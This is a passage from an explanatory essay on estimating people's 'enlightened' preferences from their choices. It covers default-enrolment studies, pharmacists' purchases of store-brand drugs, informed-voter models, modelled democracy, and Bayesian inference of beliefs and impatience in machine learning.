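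To apply this definition, the analyst has to know that Norma had forgotten what was in the box, and he has to know what she chooses when reminded. He needn't know that she was expecting bananas. To work backwards from her error instead, he would need a full account of how it changes her choices. Similarly, if the order of a list affects people's choices from three or more options but not from two, he can trust their choices from two without knowing why order matters.

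He could ask the shopper, before she sees the card, whether the two boxes contain the same drug. If she says no, and buys the generic after reading the card, he can discard her earlier choices. If she already knew, he has no such reason to discard them. If the boxes had listed no ingredients, buying the brand wouldn't have been a mistake by Bernheim's definition, because she would have made no error with the information she had. But her enlightened preference may depend on facts she has had no chance to learn, so finding it takes more than correcting such mistakes.

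Bernheim is stricter about regret than Armstrong, who proposed treating people's expressions of regret as accurate. If Norma opens the yellow box and says she would have been happier with apples, her feelings may simply have changed. But if she says she thought the box held bananas, she has identified a misunderstanding.

Bernheim, Sandro Ambuehl and Annamaria Lusardi applied these ideas to financial decisions. Suppose one investment of $10 grows by 6% a day for 15 days, and another pays $24 after 15 days. To the nearest dollar, they pay the same, but someone would give at most $12 for the first and $18 for the second. The difference alone doesn't show which price reflects what the money is worth to him. If he also fails a test on compound interest, the analyst has a reason to trust the $18. If $18 is what the money is worth to him, he could lose almost $6 by refusing the first investment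 at a price just above $12. His test score is behaviour too, but treating it as a reason to ignore one of his choices is the analyst's judgement. The researchers found that lessons on compound interest improved people's knowledge and shifted their valuations in the right direction, but the shift was indiscriminate and their decisions were no better overall.

It isn't always clear which choice to discard. The economists Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft found that shoppers buy less when price tags include sales tax than when the shop adds it at the till. They treated the choices made with tax-inclusive tags as correct. Bernheim thinks they assumed this without proving it, because their own survey showed that shoppers knew about the tax. Perhaps shoppers know about the tax but don't think of it at the shelf, in which case the ordinary tags mislead them. But a tag that mentions tax might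 instead remind people that some of their money goes to the government, and so make them more conscious of what else they could do with it. In that case, neither choice would involve a misunderstanding.

A man who plans to save and then spends may not misunderstand anything. Economists often take his plan as what he really wants. Bernheim replies that the man might equally be overthinking the future when he plans, and that people near death tend to regret having worked too hard. When there is no evidence of a misunderstanding, Bernheim would count both choices as evidence and leave saving and spending unranked.

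His method can still give a clear answer about a policy that doesn't inform anyone. Suppose a man who knows little about finance saves nothing if left alone, but saves 10% of his income after seeing advertisements with happy retirees on cruise ships. After a session with a neutral adviser, which he demonstrably understands, he chooses 8%. The analyst trusts only this choice. If the man would also choose 10% over nothing after the session, the advertisements make him better off, even though they taught him nothing.

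Some people, such as those with severe dementia, may make no choices we can trust. For them, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people whose decisions aren't suspect.

### When each person chooses only once

An employer's records usually show each new employee under only one default, so nobody can check whether she would have chosen differently under another. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, found a way to use such records when there are two options and two frames. Suppose 50% of new employees join a pension plan when they have to opt in, and 90% are in the plan when the company enrols them automatically. The method needs four assumptions:

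| Assumption | What it means here |
|---|---|
| Frame separability | The default doesn't change whether an employee prefers to be in the plan |
| Frame exogeneity | Which default an employee gets is unrelated to how she would choose under either |
| Consistency principle | An employee who would make the same choice under both defaults prefers what she chooses |
| Frame monotonicity | Nobody would enrol if she had to opt in but leave if the company enrolled her |

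The last assumption implies that anyone who opts in would also stay in after automatic enrolment, so 50% of employees would enrol under either default. It also implies that the 10% who leave after automatic enrolment would not have opted in. The other 40% follow the default. Frame exogeneity lets us combine these figures, although they come from different employees.

The consistent choosers are therefore 60% of the workforce, and by the consistency principle, 50 out of every 60 of them, or 83%, prefer to be in the plan. If Y₀ is the share who enrol when they must opt in, and Y₁ the share in the plan under automatic enrolment, then

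share of consistent choosers who prefer enrolment = Y₀ / (Y₀ + 1 − Y₁)

Employees who follow the default don't reveal which option they prefer. The share of the workforce that prefers enrolment could therefore be anywhere from 50%, if all of these employees would rather be out of the plan, to 90%, if they would all rather be in it.

These results change if some employees are contrarians who enrol only when they have to opt in. If 5% are contrarians, they are among both the 50% who opt in and the 10% who opt out, so only 45% of employees always enrol and only 5% never do. The share of consistent choosers who prefer enrolment is then 90%, not 83%. Goldin and Reck show that contrarians always move the estimate closer to one half. Without the monotonicity assumption, we can conclude only that at least 83% of consistent choosers, and at least 40% of all employees, prefer to be in the plan.

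Contrarians could even hide what most people want. Suppose another company has 30% of employees in its plan when they must opt in and 40% under automatic enrolment. If 30% are contrarians and 40% follow the default, nobody enrols under both. The 70% whose choice depends on the default might all prefer to be in the plan, even though most employees stay out under either default.

### A pension plan that changed its default

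Goldin and Reck applied the method to a large American health care and insurance firm that began automatically enrolling new employees in its savings plan in April 1998. The default contribution was 3% of salary. The firm added 50 cents for each dollar an employee saved, up to 6% of salary, but employees had to stay for two years to keep the firm's money. The share of employees in the plan was 49.1% when they had to opt in and 85.9% under automatic enrolment.

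The assumptions seem plausible here. Employees hired before and after the change had similar characteristics, and automatic enrolment raised participation in every group that Goldin and Reck examined. Employees also don't seem to have changed their preferences by taking the default as advice from their employer. Those whom the firm didn't enrol automatically did not move their contributions towards the 3% default, as they might have if they had seen it as a recommendation.

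By the formula, 63.2% of employees were consistent choosers, and 77.7% of these preferred to be in the plan. To say more about the whole workforce, Goldin and Reck needed further assumptions about those who followed the default.

| Assumptions | Default-followers who prefer enrolment | All employees who prefer enrolment |
|---|---|---|
| The first three only | 0–100% | 35–100% |
| All four | 0–100% | 49–86% |
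| All four, and default-followers want the same as consistent choosers | 78% | 78% |
| All four, and default-followers are no keener than consistent choosers | 0–78% | 49–78% |
| All four, and default-followers want the same as consistent choosers of similar pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| All four, and people opt out only when the benefit exceeds the effort | 56% | 69% |

The evidence suggests that default-followers have different preferences from other employees. Employees who earned over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to make the same choice whatever the default than those who earned under $20,000. Among these consistent choosers, the higher earners were also about 41 points more likely to prefer the plan. Since default-followers were more common in groups where fewer consistent choosers preferred the plan, Goldin and Reck think default-followers were probably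 less likely to prefer it overall.

They allowed for this by estimating preferences separately for each combination of pay, age, sex and race, and assuming that default-followers wanted the same things as consistent choosers in their own group, which gives the 71% in the table. But two employees with the same pay and age may differ in how much they care. If people override a default only when they have enough to gain, those who follow it care least, and their preferences will be more evenly split. The last row of the table comes from a model that works this way and assumes that opting out takes the same effort for everyone in a group.

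All the estimates that give a single figure put support for the plan well above half. Most employees probably preferred to be in the plan, given what they believed about it, but the data alone don't show how large the majority was.

A company could learn more by changing something that affects whether people decide for themselves but not what they want. Goldin and Reck call this a decision quality instrument. In the earlier example, 50% of employees opt in and 90% stay in after automatic enrolment. Suppose that with a much simpler form, given to some employees at random, 60% opt in and 80% stay in. Consistent choosers then rise from 60% to 80% of the workforce, and half of the additional ones prefer to be in the plan. The share of all employees who prefer to be in the plan must now be between 60% and 80%, rather than between 50% and 90%. These conclusions wouldn't follow if the simpler form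 also made the plan look more attractive.

Some people who keep the default have thought carefully about it. Goldin and Reck's *Online Appendix* (2018) allows for people who don't know which option is better for them until they look into it. An employee who expects to dislike the plan might investigate when the company enrols her, discover that she wants it, and stay. If she had to opt in, she wouldn't investigate. Her choice to stay reflects what she wants, but the records don't distinguish her from someone who stayed without considering it.

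### When people make the same mistake in every frame

The consistency principle fails if a mistake affects people's choices under both defaults. Suppose the 10% who never enrol at our imaginary company wrongly believe that they would lose their savings if they changed jobs, and that they would all join if they knew the truth. Suppose also that everyone else is well informed. The 10% stay out whatever the default, so the method counts them as preferring to be out. But all the consistent choosers, not just 83%, have an enlightened preference for enrolment. The share of the whole workforce with that preference is therefore between 60% and 100%, not between 50% and 90%. More data of the same kind would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

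Goldin and Reck give the example of people who put too much weight on having money now. Changing the default may change what some of them choose, but others will take the immediate money under either default and regard it as a poor choice from a longer view. This could have affected Goldin and Reck's pension estimates. They estimated that most consistent choosers, those who choose the same option under either default, preferred to stay out of the plan in every group of employees under 30 who earned less than $20,000. These employees may have been impatient, or they may have expected to leave before they could keep the firm's contributions.

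Goldin and Reck compared each group's estimated preference for the plan with the share of its members still at the firm two years later. Groups liked the plan more when their members tended to stay, and a straight line accounted for over 90% of the variation between groups. This supports the more sensible explanation, but it doesn't rule out impatience, since people who soon change jobs may also be less patient with their savings.

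Bernheim and Rangel's rule has the same weakness. If a shopper buys the brand out of a false belief, moving the boxes around won't change her choice, and the rule will rank the brand first. The analyst discovers a conflict only when the pharmacist puts up the card with the ingredients. So consistency across frames is good evidence that a choice isn't due to a particular mistake only if at least one frame would have corrected it.

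Researchers can add frames to test for mistakes they suspect. For the impatient savers, Goldin and Reck suggest varying both the default and whether the earlier payment is immediate. Bernheim describes a student who will pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if she passes a physics test. She remembers passing 70% of her recent science tests, but the true figure is 90%. Once someone reminds her, she will pay $80. Bernheim would trust the $80 if further questions uncovered no other relevant fact she had wrong, so his confidence depends on which questions the researcher thought to ask.

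## Can better-informed people stand in for everyone else?

A researcher can study the choices of people who already know the relevant facts, such as pharmacists buying painkillers, instead of guessing which facts other people lack.

### What pharmacists buy

In 2013, the American pharmacy chain CVS sold 100 Bayer aspirin tablets for $6.29 and 100 of its own, with the same dose and active ingredient, for $1.99. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) asked whether people who know a lot about drugs pay extra for the brand. They used records from 2004 to 2011 for a panel of American households who scan the barcodes of the packaged goods they buy. They also asked panel members about their jobs and had them pick the active ingredients of five well-known headache remedies from a list. The average respondent got 59% right, and the average pharmacist 89%.

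| Household's main shopper | National brands' share of the headache pills they buy |
|---|---|
| Average | 26% |
| Knows none of the five ingredients | just under 40% |
| Knows all five | just over 15% |
| Pharmacist | 8.5% |

The 8.5% figure probably overstates how often pharmacists choose a national brand, because other members of their households buy some of the pills. Pharmacists who live alone choose one 5% of the time.

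People who know the ingredients may buy differently for some other reason. For example, someone who likes to save money may both buy the store's own brand and take the time to read labels. Occupation is better evidence, since people rarely choose one because of which aspirin they prefer. Bronnenberg and colleagues compared people who shopped at the same chain in the same region and quarter, and adjusted for income, age, race and household type. Pharmacists and doctors were 15 percentage points more likely than people outside health care to buy the store brand. The gap was 14 points among shoppers who weren't currently working, so free samples and staff discounts don't explain it. Among shoppers who knew all five ingredients and thought store brands just as safe, the gap shrank to a statistically insignificant 3 points, as we would expect if pharmacists buy differently because of what they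 know.

To infer what uninformed shoppers would want, Bronnenberg and colleagues assume that the brand's true value over the generic is the same for them as for informed shoppers. This value can be above zero, since a brand might be more reliable or just more comforting. Suppose the brand costs $3 more than the generic, and pharmacists, who are informed, would pay at most 50 cents more. The method then implies that an uninformed shopper who pays the extra $3 loses $2.50. This is right for shopper A, who has a false belief about the drug. But the method wrongly counts shopper B, who likes the name itself, as mistaken because pharmacists don't share her taste.

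If pharmacists cared less about brand names in general, they should also buy more store-brand salt, sugar and baking soda, but Bronnenberg and colleagues found a difference of only 0.2 percentage points and could rule out one above 5.2. Chefs, who know about these products, were 12 points more likely than similar shoppers to buy the store brand. These results are good evidence that expertise matters. But chefs were also 11 points more likely to buy store-brand headache remedies, which fits less well. Some of their knowledge may carry over to medicine, or they may be less attached to brands.

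Experts don't always reject brands. Across 241 kinds of food and drink, being a chef made people more likely to buy the store brand in 148 and less likely in 93. On average, being a chef reduced the chance of buying a national brand by 2%, compared with about 25% for pharmacists and doctors buying health products. If chefs are a good guide, most people who pay extra for branded food aren't making a mistake that better information would correct.

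Bronnenberg and colleagues also estimated that if everyone knew as much about headache remedies as a pharmacist or doctor, and prices stayed the same, consumers would gain the equivalent of 4% of what they spend on these products, or about $115 million a year. The estimate depends on a model of how tastes vary and how firms set prices. It also assumes that information doesn't change how well a drug works, so it would be too high if some shoppers get real relief from believing in the brand.

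### Estimating what informed voters would want

We can't assume that the members of any profession know how to vote. Political scientists therefore compare people who do well on quizzes about politics with people who do badly. The main work is by Larry Bartels, Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter, and Scott Althaus. In *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach*, the economist Bryan Caplan calls their method the "enlightened preference" method.

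Some political scientists think voters get by with shortcuts, such as following a party they trust. If these shortcuts work, ill-informed voters should vote much as they would if they knew more. Samuel Popkin gave the example of President Gerald Ford, who tried to eat a tamale without removing its husk. Popkin thought this gave Mexican American voters an easy test of how well Ford understood their concerns. Bartels, in *How smart is the American voter?*, asks whether that test was reliable.

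Researchers first ask a sample of people factual questions about politics, such as who holds a particular office or which party controls Congress, and record each person's opinions and characteristics, including age, income, education and religion. They then fit a statistical model that predicts opinions from knowledge and these characteristics. Finally, they use the model to predict what each person would favour if she had a top score on the factual questions but the same characteristics, and average the predictions.

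Suppose a city is considering a charge for driving into its centre. A survey covers 1,000 people, half in the city and half in the surrounding towns, and includes a pass-or-fail quiz.

| | Number who passed | Support among them | Number who failed | Support among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City residents | 300 | 70% | 200 | 50% |
| Town residents | 100 | 20% | 400 | 45% |

In all, 510 people support the charge, or 51%. Let P be the probability that someone supports it. Let K be 1 if she passed the quiz and 0 if she failed, and let T be 1 if she lives in a town and 0 if she lives in the city. This model fits the table:

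ln(P / (1 − P)) = 0.85K − 0.20T − 2.03KT

The last term lets knowledge affect the two groups differently. For a town resident who failed, the right-hand side is −0.20, which makes P 45%. Changing her K from 0 to 1 lowers the right-hand side to −1.38 and P to 20%. For a city resident who failed, the same change raises P from 50% to 70%. With everyone's K set to 1, the model predicts support from 350 city residents and 100 town residents, or 45% of the sample, so the charge no longer has a majority.

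Of the 400 people who passed, 230 (57.5%) support the charge. Applying that figure to everyone would give a different answer, because three-quarters of those who passed live in the city. The method corrects for this by using informed city residents to predict the views of other city residents, and informed town residents to predict those of other town residents.

Changes in individual opinions also partly cancel out. The 200 city residents who failed move 20 points towards the charge, and the 400 town residents who failed move 25 points against it. The average person moves 14 points in one direction or the other, but total support falls by only 6 points.

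Real models include many more characteristics. *The Case for Modelled Democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) applies a model with 67 parameters, estimated from 1,467 people, to the UK's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. With so many characteristics, few people with top scores will closely resemble any given voter. The estimate for that voter therefore depends on the assumption that patterns in the whole sample also hold for people like her.

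### How much opinions move

Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, applied the method to policy questions from American surveys in 1988 and 1992. He found that the public could look more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would if everyone were equally well informed. He extended the work in his 2003 book, *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, whose estimates, according to Ahlstrom-Vij, differ from surveyed opinion by an average of 6.5 percentage points for the public as a whole and 12.8 points for individuals. The individual differences were largest on taxes and spending, at 15.7 points, and abortion, at 14.6. Estimated informed opinion was less hawkish but more interventionist on foreign policy than surveyed opinion. It was also less conservative on the environment and equal rights, and more conservative on morality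 and the limits of government.

Bartels studied the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He estimated that full information would have changed an individual's chance of voting for a candidate by about ten percentage points on average. These differences mostly cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better. These results count against the idea that shortcuts make up for ignorance, although the same candidates would have won all six elections.

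Researchers have since applied the method in countries with more parties, where informed voters have more options to switch to. Ahlstrom-Vij (2024) gathers several of their estimates in *Political Knowledge*.

| Elections | Estimated effect of full information | Elections with a likely change of outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Six in Canada | 2.3 points per party on average | 1 |
| Six in Sweden | Right-wing parties gain 2.7 points on average | 2 |
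| Three for the European Parliament, in Denmark, Finland and Sweden | 3.5 points per party on average, with two changes above 10 points | not given |

Estimates of enlightened preferences can depend heavily on the model, as those for the EU referendum show. *As We Like It* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen, 2023) responds to politicians who treated the result as "the will of the people". It uses the same 2017 survey as Ahlstrom-Vij's earlier article.

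| Model | Support for staying in the EU, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Ahlstrom-Vij's main model | 49.4% to 54.5% | 5.1 points |
| The same, ignoring party and union membership | 49.4% to 55.7% | 6.3 points |
| The main model, adjusting for authoritarianism | 49.4% to 51.9% | 2.5 points |
| Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen, adjusting for party | 48.1% to 57.8% | 9.7 points |
| Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen, ignoring party | 48.1% to 58.7% | 10.6 points |

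In all five models, informed voters choose to stay, but the largest change is four times the smallest. This may be partly because the starting points differ. Ahlstrom-Vij started from the votes that survey respondents reported, while he and Allen started from the official result. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen's figures may therefore include some difference between the survey and the electorate, as well as the effect of information.

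The models also differ in which characteristics they hold fixed. If researchers held nothing fixed, they would predict the same view for everyone and learn little about what any particular person would want. But if they held all of someone's attitudes fixed, information could never change her mind. Ahlstrom-Vij's main model holds party fixed because he considers it a central part of a person's political self. He and Allen later argued that learning where the parties stand can change which party someone supports. If so, holding party fixed hides part of the effect of information.

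Authoritarianism raises the same problem. It predicts political opinions well, and controlling for it halves the estimated change. Ahlstrom-Vij leaves it out of his main model because he thinks that being informed affects how an authoritarian disposition develops and how it shapes people's attitudes. Whether to leave it out is partly a question of fact, but researchers also have to decide which traits a voter must keep to remain the same person once informed. That decision is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable.

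### Are informed people comparable to everyone else?

Pharmacists and top scorers can stand in for others only if informed and uninformed people with the same recorded characteristics would want the same things once equally informed. Let Y be what a person would choose if informed, K whether she is informed now, and X her recorded characteristics. The assumption is that, for every option a,

P(Y = a | K = 1, X) = P(Y = a | K = 0, X)

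Researchers can observe what informed people choose, but not what uninformed people would choose if they were informed. Using the first to estimate the second assumes that the two match. Goldin and Reck made a similar assumption when they used employees who ignored the default to estimate what other employees of the same age and pay wanted.

Without the assumption, the survey about the driving charge shows very little. Of the 400 informed respondents, 230 support the charge. The other 600 might all support it if they knew more, or all oppose it, so informed support among all 1,000 respondents could be anywhere from 23% to 83%.

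The assumption can fail because people choose what to learn about. In Caplan's example, people who know a lot about reptiles buy more of them, but probably because an interest in reptiles led them to do both. He expects this to be a bigger problem for consumer goods than for politics, since few people study international trade for fun. But people also learn about politics when a policy affects them, and this can seriously distort the estimates.

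Suppose 200 of the 500 town residents drive to work in the city centre, and so follow the city's politics closely. The survey doesn't record who drives there.

| Town residents | Passed the quiz | Failed | Support in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to work in the centre | 80 | 120 | 10% |
| Don't | 20 | 280 | 60% |

In this version of the story, information doesn't change anyone's view of the charge. Most drivers oppose it and most other people favour it, whether or not they passed. Among those who passed, 8 drivers and 12 others support it, or 20 out of 100. Among those who failed, 12 drivers and 168 others support it, or 180 out of 400. These are the same 20% and 45% as before. The model treats the 25-point gap as the effect of knowledge, although it comes entirely from who chose to learn.

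If the effect of information in the city is real, 350 city residents and 200 town residents would support the charge once informed, or 55% in total. The poll found 51% support, so the method's correction to 45% would move the estimate away from the truth.

Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen try to make informed and uninformed people more alike. They estimate each person's chance of getting every quiz question right from gender, age, income and education, then weight people so that both groups have a similar mix of these characteristics. Their model of how people vote also adjusts for remaining differences. Using both steps gives some protection if one of the two models is wrong, but neither step can balance a trait that the survey missed, such as whether someone drives to work. The survey would have to ask about driving, because surveying more people wouldn't help. The survey also took place about a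 year after the referendum, so it measured what people knew in 2017, not when they voted. Some may have followed politics more closely because of how they had voted or how the result affected them.

Interest in politics may also come with biased reasoning. In a study Ahlstrom-Vij discusses, Charles Taber and Milton Lodge argue that knowledgeable people are better at finding reasons to reject facts that don't suit them. The philosopher Michael Hannon suggests that strong loyalty to a party leads people both to learn about politics and to reason in this way. If Hannon is right, a model that raises everyone's quiz score may partly predict what they would think if they were more partisan.

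Ahlstrom-Vij replies that some stubbornness may be useful where lies and misinformation are common, because it protects people whose views are already well founded. That may be a reason to want stubborn citizens. But an enlightened preference requires better reasoning as well as better information, and someone who rejects true and false challenges alike doesn't meet the reasoning requirement.

In *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ*, Caplan quotes the political scientist Robert Erikson's doubts about Althaus's results. Erikson points out that Althaus's informed electorate favors free markets more and government services less, yet is more willing to pay taxes. Poor people move furthest to the right on redistribution, so the classes disagree less. Caplan welcomes the results. He suspects that political scientists would find them absurd mainly because of their own left-wing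 views, though he isn't sure that Erikson meant this.

The finding on poor people calls for caution because few of them get top knowledge scores, and those who do may be unusual in ways that a survey doesn't record. For example, a graduate student with a low income may expect to earn much more in ten years. If many high-scoring poor people are like this, the model will attribute their views on redistribution to people who expect to stay poor.

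### Does a quiz measure the right knowledge?

The method's definition of an informed person also differs quite a bit from that of political theorists. Althaus's book quotes Jane Mansbridge, who defined people's interests as what they would prefer with perfect information, including what they would learn from living with the consequences of each choice. In practice, "fully informed" usually means getting every knowledge question right. In the referendum survey, 26% of people answered all six correctly.

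The political scientist Arthur Lupia objects that academics and journalists choose quiz questions that matter to people like themselves. He asks what good it does an ordinary citizen to know the name of the Chief Justice. Someone could know none of the answers and still know enough to choose well.

Ahlstrom-Vij answers that the questions serve to detect knowledge, much as a doctor uses a symptom to detect a disease. People who follow British politics generally know that the House of Commons has more than 100 members, even though nobody needs to know this to vote sensibly. He cites Delli Carpini and Keeter's findings that people who know a lot about one area of politics tend to know a lot about others, and that a five-question test does about as well as a longer one. Scores also agree with interviewers' impressions of how well informed people are.

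This is a good defence of the quiz as a way to find informed people, but it makes it harder to say what the model predicts. Teaching someone the size of the House of Commons wouldn't make her vote like a person who has followed politics for twenty years. When the model raises her score, it assigns her the predicted opinions of people who have that score and everything that usually comes with it. This includes relevant facts, but may also include confidence, different friends and an interest in political argument.

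High scorers may also lack the facts that matter for a particular question. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), Martin Gilens found that knowing specific facts, such as whether crime was rising or how much of the federal budget went to foreign aid, affected people's opinions in ways that general political knowledge didn't capture. If people with perfect scores overestimate spending on foreign aid, the method will treat the opinions they base on that mistake as what everyone else would think if better informed. Similarly, a false belief common among pharmacists would be mistaken for expert knowledge in the painkiller study.

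Another objection to Ahlstrom-Vij's model is that quizzes miss what people learn from experience, such as what it is like to go hungry. He replies that the model holds each person's income and race fixed, so it preserves the knowledge that usually comes with them. This works if high scorers with low incomes have had the same experiences as other people with low incomes. If some are graduate students who have never gone hungry, the model will lose some of what poorer people know.

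### Giving people the information

Researchers can avoid comparing different kinds of people by choosing at random who receives some information. Apart from chance differences, the people who receive it will then resemble those who don't, even in traits that nobody measured.

In a survey, Gilens gave randomly chosen people facts about crime or foreign aid and compared their opinions with those of people who weren't given the facts. The facts changed people's opinions, and the effect was largest among those who already knew most about politics. These people serve as the "fully informed" in other studies, so we can't take their existing opinions as final.

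Hunt Allcott and Dmitry Taubinsky (2015) ran a similar experiment with light bulbs in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*. They gave people online a shopping budget and asked them to choose between traditional and energy-efficient bulbs at a range of prices. Some people then learned how much each bulb would cost to run, and everyone chose again. On average, the information raised what people would pay for the efficient bulb, but many still preferred the traditional one. This design helps with shoppers like A and B because each person's second set of choices shows what she wants once she has the information, so nobody has to stand in for her. In a second experiment, in shops, information had no clear effect on sales.

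Bronnenberg and colleagues mention a 1983 study in which Cox, Coney and Ruppe told painkiller shoppers that products had similar active ingredients, with no discernible effect on what they chose. This need not conflict with the habits of pharmacists, who know more than this one fact. They also know which facts matter and how to use them. The shoppers may have doubted what they heard, believed it but thought the brand was better in some other way, or been like shopper B.

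These explanations imply different enlightened preferences for the consumers. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen stress that being told something is different from knowing it. Someone who would vote differently if she knew a fact may refuse to believe it when a campaigner tells her. An experiment that measures only how people respond to being told a fact can therefore miss the effect of knowing it.

Researchers can partly correct for this by checking who learned the fact. Suppose a pharmacy gives a random half of its customers a leaflet about active ingredients.

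| | Know that the drugs are the same | Buy the brand |
|---|---|---|
| Without the leaflet | 60% | 26% |
| With the leaflet | 75% | 20% |

The leaflet informs an extra 15 customers in every 100 and reduces the number who buy the brand by 6. If it changes purchases only by teaching customers that the drugs are the same, and never leaves anyone less informed, then it cut brand purchases by 40 percentage points among those who learned this from it. But 25 customers in every 100 still don't know. To predict what they would buy if they did, we have to assume that they would respond as the people who learned from the leaflet did. That assumption may be wrong, because the people who most love the brand may also be the least willing to believe that the generic is just as good.

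The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polls to find out what the public would think if it had a good chance to consider an issue. Organisers bring together a representative sample of citizens for a few days, give them high-quality information, and see how their opinions change. Participants also discuss the issue, so a change may come from hearing other people's views as well as from learning facts.

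Althaus and Ahlstrom-Vij doubt that a few days at a deliberative poll are enough to make someone well informed. People who have followed politics for years have facts and ways of thinking that help them interpret new information. A poll participant can hear the same arguments as a well-informed person and learn much less from them. The poll is therefore a reasonable test of what she thinks after a few days' study, but a weak one of what she would think if she were well informed.

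Sturgis (2003) compared deliberative polling with the regression method on the same respondents, and the two gave broadly similar estimates. Both indicated that political awareness strongly affects individuals' opinions across a range of major issues. The individual changes mostly cancelled out, so public opinion as a whole usually moved only modestly, but it moved substantially on a significant minority of issues.

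This agreement is encouraging because the methods have different weaknesses. A regression compares people who know a lot with people who know less, so some other difference between them can look like an effect of knowledge. A deliberative poll avoids this error because it compares the same people before and after deliberation. If people who follow politics had wanted very different things from everyone else, we would expect the estimates to differ more. Both methods could still be wrong for different reasons and happen to match, for instance if discussion pushed participants towards the views that educated people tend to hold. Similar totals also don't show that both methods were right about the same individuals.

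### From groups to individuals

Ahlstrom-Vij proposes using the regression method to decide elections. In this system, which he calls modelled democracy, everyone would state a preference and take a short quiz. A statistical model would then estimate how they would have voted if fully informed, and those estimates would determine the result. He describes the idea as radical, controversial and incomplete, and argues only that it deserves further study.

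His main argument for modelled democracy is that it would deal with public ignorance without taking the vote from anyone. John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes, but their shared background might give them shared biases. Modelled democracy uses the views of better-informed people who resemble a poor farm worker to estimate what she would want if she knew more, so a rich graduate's opinion doesn't replace hers.

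He and Allen add that ordinary elections already favour the privileged. People with more money and education tend to know more about politics, so their votes are more likely to match what they would want if informed. Althaus found that opinions changed more with information among poor people, rural people and those who hadn't finished school. A government that acts on everyone's stated views without adjusting for what they know will therefore serve the well-off better, even if it counts all votes equally.

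This argument is persuasive if the model's estimates are accurate for disadvantaged people. But these groups have the fewest high scorers, so the model has the least evidence about them, and it also makes its largest corrections to their views. If those few high scorers are unusual, the model could replace poor people's mistakes with the preferences of people who don't share their interests. Ahlstrom-Vij suggests averaging the results of several reasonable models, which would reduce the influence of any one choice of characteristics. Averaging wouldn't remove an error that all the models share, such as having no data on who drives to work.

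For now, the estimates seem better suited to the more modest use that Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen propose in their joint article. On their proposal, a large gap between actual and modelled opinion is a warning that a result may depend on what voters happened to know. A politician could heed that warning without accepting that the model had found the real winner.

Caplan points out that elections are in one way an easier case than shopping. Everyone has to live with the same policy, so it is enough to know how many people would support it if informed. The model can be wrong about particular voters as long as the errors cancel out. But shoppers can each choose a different product, and an average may not show what suits a particular shopper, because what a statistician treats as random error in the model may be her own taste.

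Suppose 26% of a pharmacy's customers buy the brand, and 9% would buy it if they knew as much as a pharmacist. Of every 26 current brand buyers, at most 9 would still want it, so at least 17 would switch. If the pharmacist had to choose for one of them without speaking to her, he would usually be right to give her the generic. But she might be shopper B, so he would do better to tell her what is in the two boxes and let her choose.

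## How well do machine-learning methods handle people who err or change their minds?

A recommendation system or a household robot mostly has to learn what people want from what they do, so its designers must decide how it should treat their mistakes. They usually use the softmax rule, which treats every departure from the best action as random noise. But a shopper who wrongly thinks the brand-name medicine is stronger buys it every time, and the rule will count this consistent error as a preference for the brand.

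### Inferring false beliefs and impatience along with preferences

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) made an early attempt to do better with people like a smoker who smokes every day but wishes she could quit and regrets each cigarette.

Their machine infers several things at once: how much a person values each outcome, what she believes, how impatient she is, whether she foresees her own impatience, and how noisy her choices are. It starts by treating every value within a set range as equally likely. For each combination θ of these features, it calculates how probable the observed actions would be, and then applies Bayes' rule:

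P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

They model impatience as hyperbolic discounting, in which an outcome d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. If k = 1 and each step is a day, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 counts for only $55. But she would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, since these count for $3.44 and $3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

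In their main example, a diner walks through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. She sets off along the shortest route to the café but goes into one of the donut shops on the way. If she had wanted a donut all along, she could have gone to the other branch, which was closer to where she started.

Impatience can explain her walk. Suppose a donut gives her 10 units of pleasure at once and takes away 4 a step later, while the café gives her 4 at once and 12 a step later. She starts six steps from the café and three from the nearer donut shop. With k = 1, the café is worth 4/7 + 12/8 = 2.07 to her and the donut shop 10/4 − 4/5 = 1.70, so she heads for the café. But her route takes her within one step of the other donut shop while the café is still three steps away. At that point the donut is worth 10/2 − 4/3 = 3.67 and the café only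 4/4 + 12/5 = 3.40, so she goes in for the donut.

Evans and colleagues call this diner naive because she does not foresee that the donuts will tempt her. A sophisticated diner with the same tastes foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to the café to avoid the shop.

The machine infers from the naive diner's walk that she either chooses very noisily or is impatient without knowing it. If she is impatient, she must value the café more than a donut, because she set off for it, but not by enough to walk past the donut shop. If the noodle shop on the sophisticated diner's route is closed, there is another possible explanation for her detour, since she may have gone there for noodles without knowing it was closed. The machine can't tell from one walk which explanation is right, so it keeps both. She probably likes noodles if she thought the shop was open, but her walk is no evidence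 either way if she knew it was closed.

A programmer who had separate estimates of a diner's tastes, beliefs and impatience could replace the diner's false beliefs with true ones, set the impatience parameter k to zero, and predict where the diner would then eat. That prediction would be an estimate of an enlightened preference. A LessWrong commenter suggested a procedure much like this one for the woman with the glass of bleach.

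Evans and colleagues tested their model by comparing its conclusions with people's. In one test, a diner ended up at a donut shop on two of three trips and at the café on the other. A model that allowed only for noise inferred that she preferred donuts, but theirs gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought she preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so people may be evenly split.

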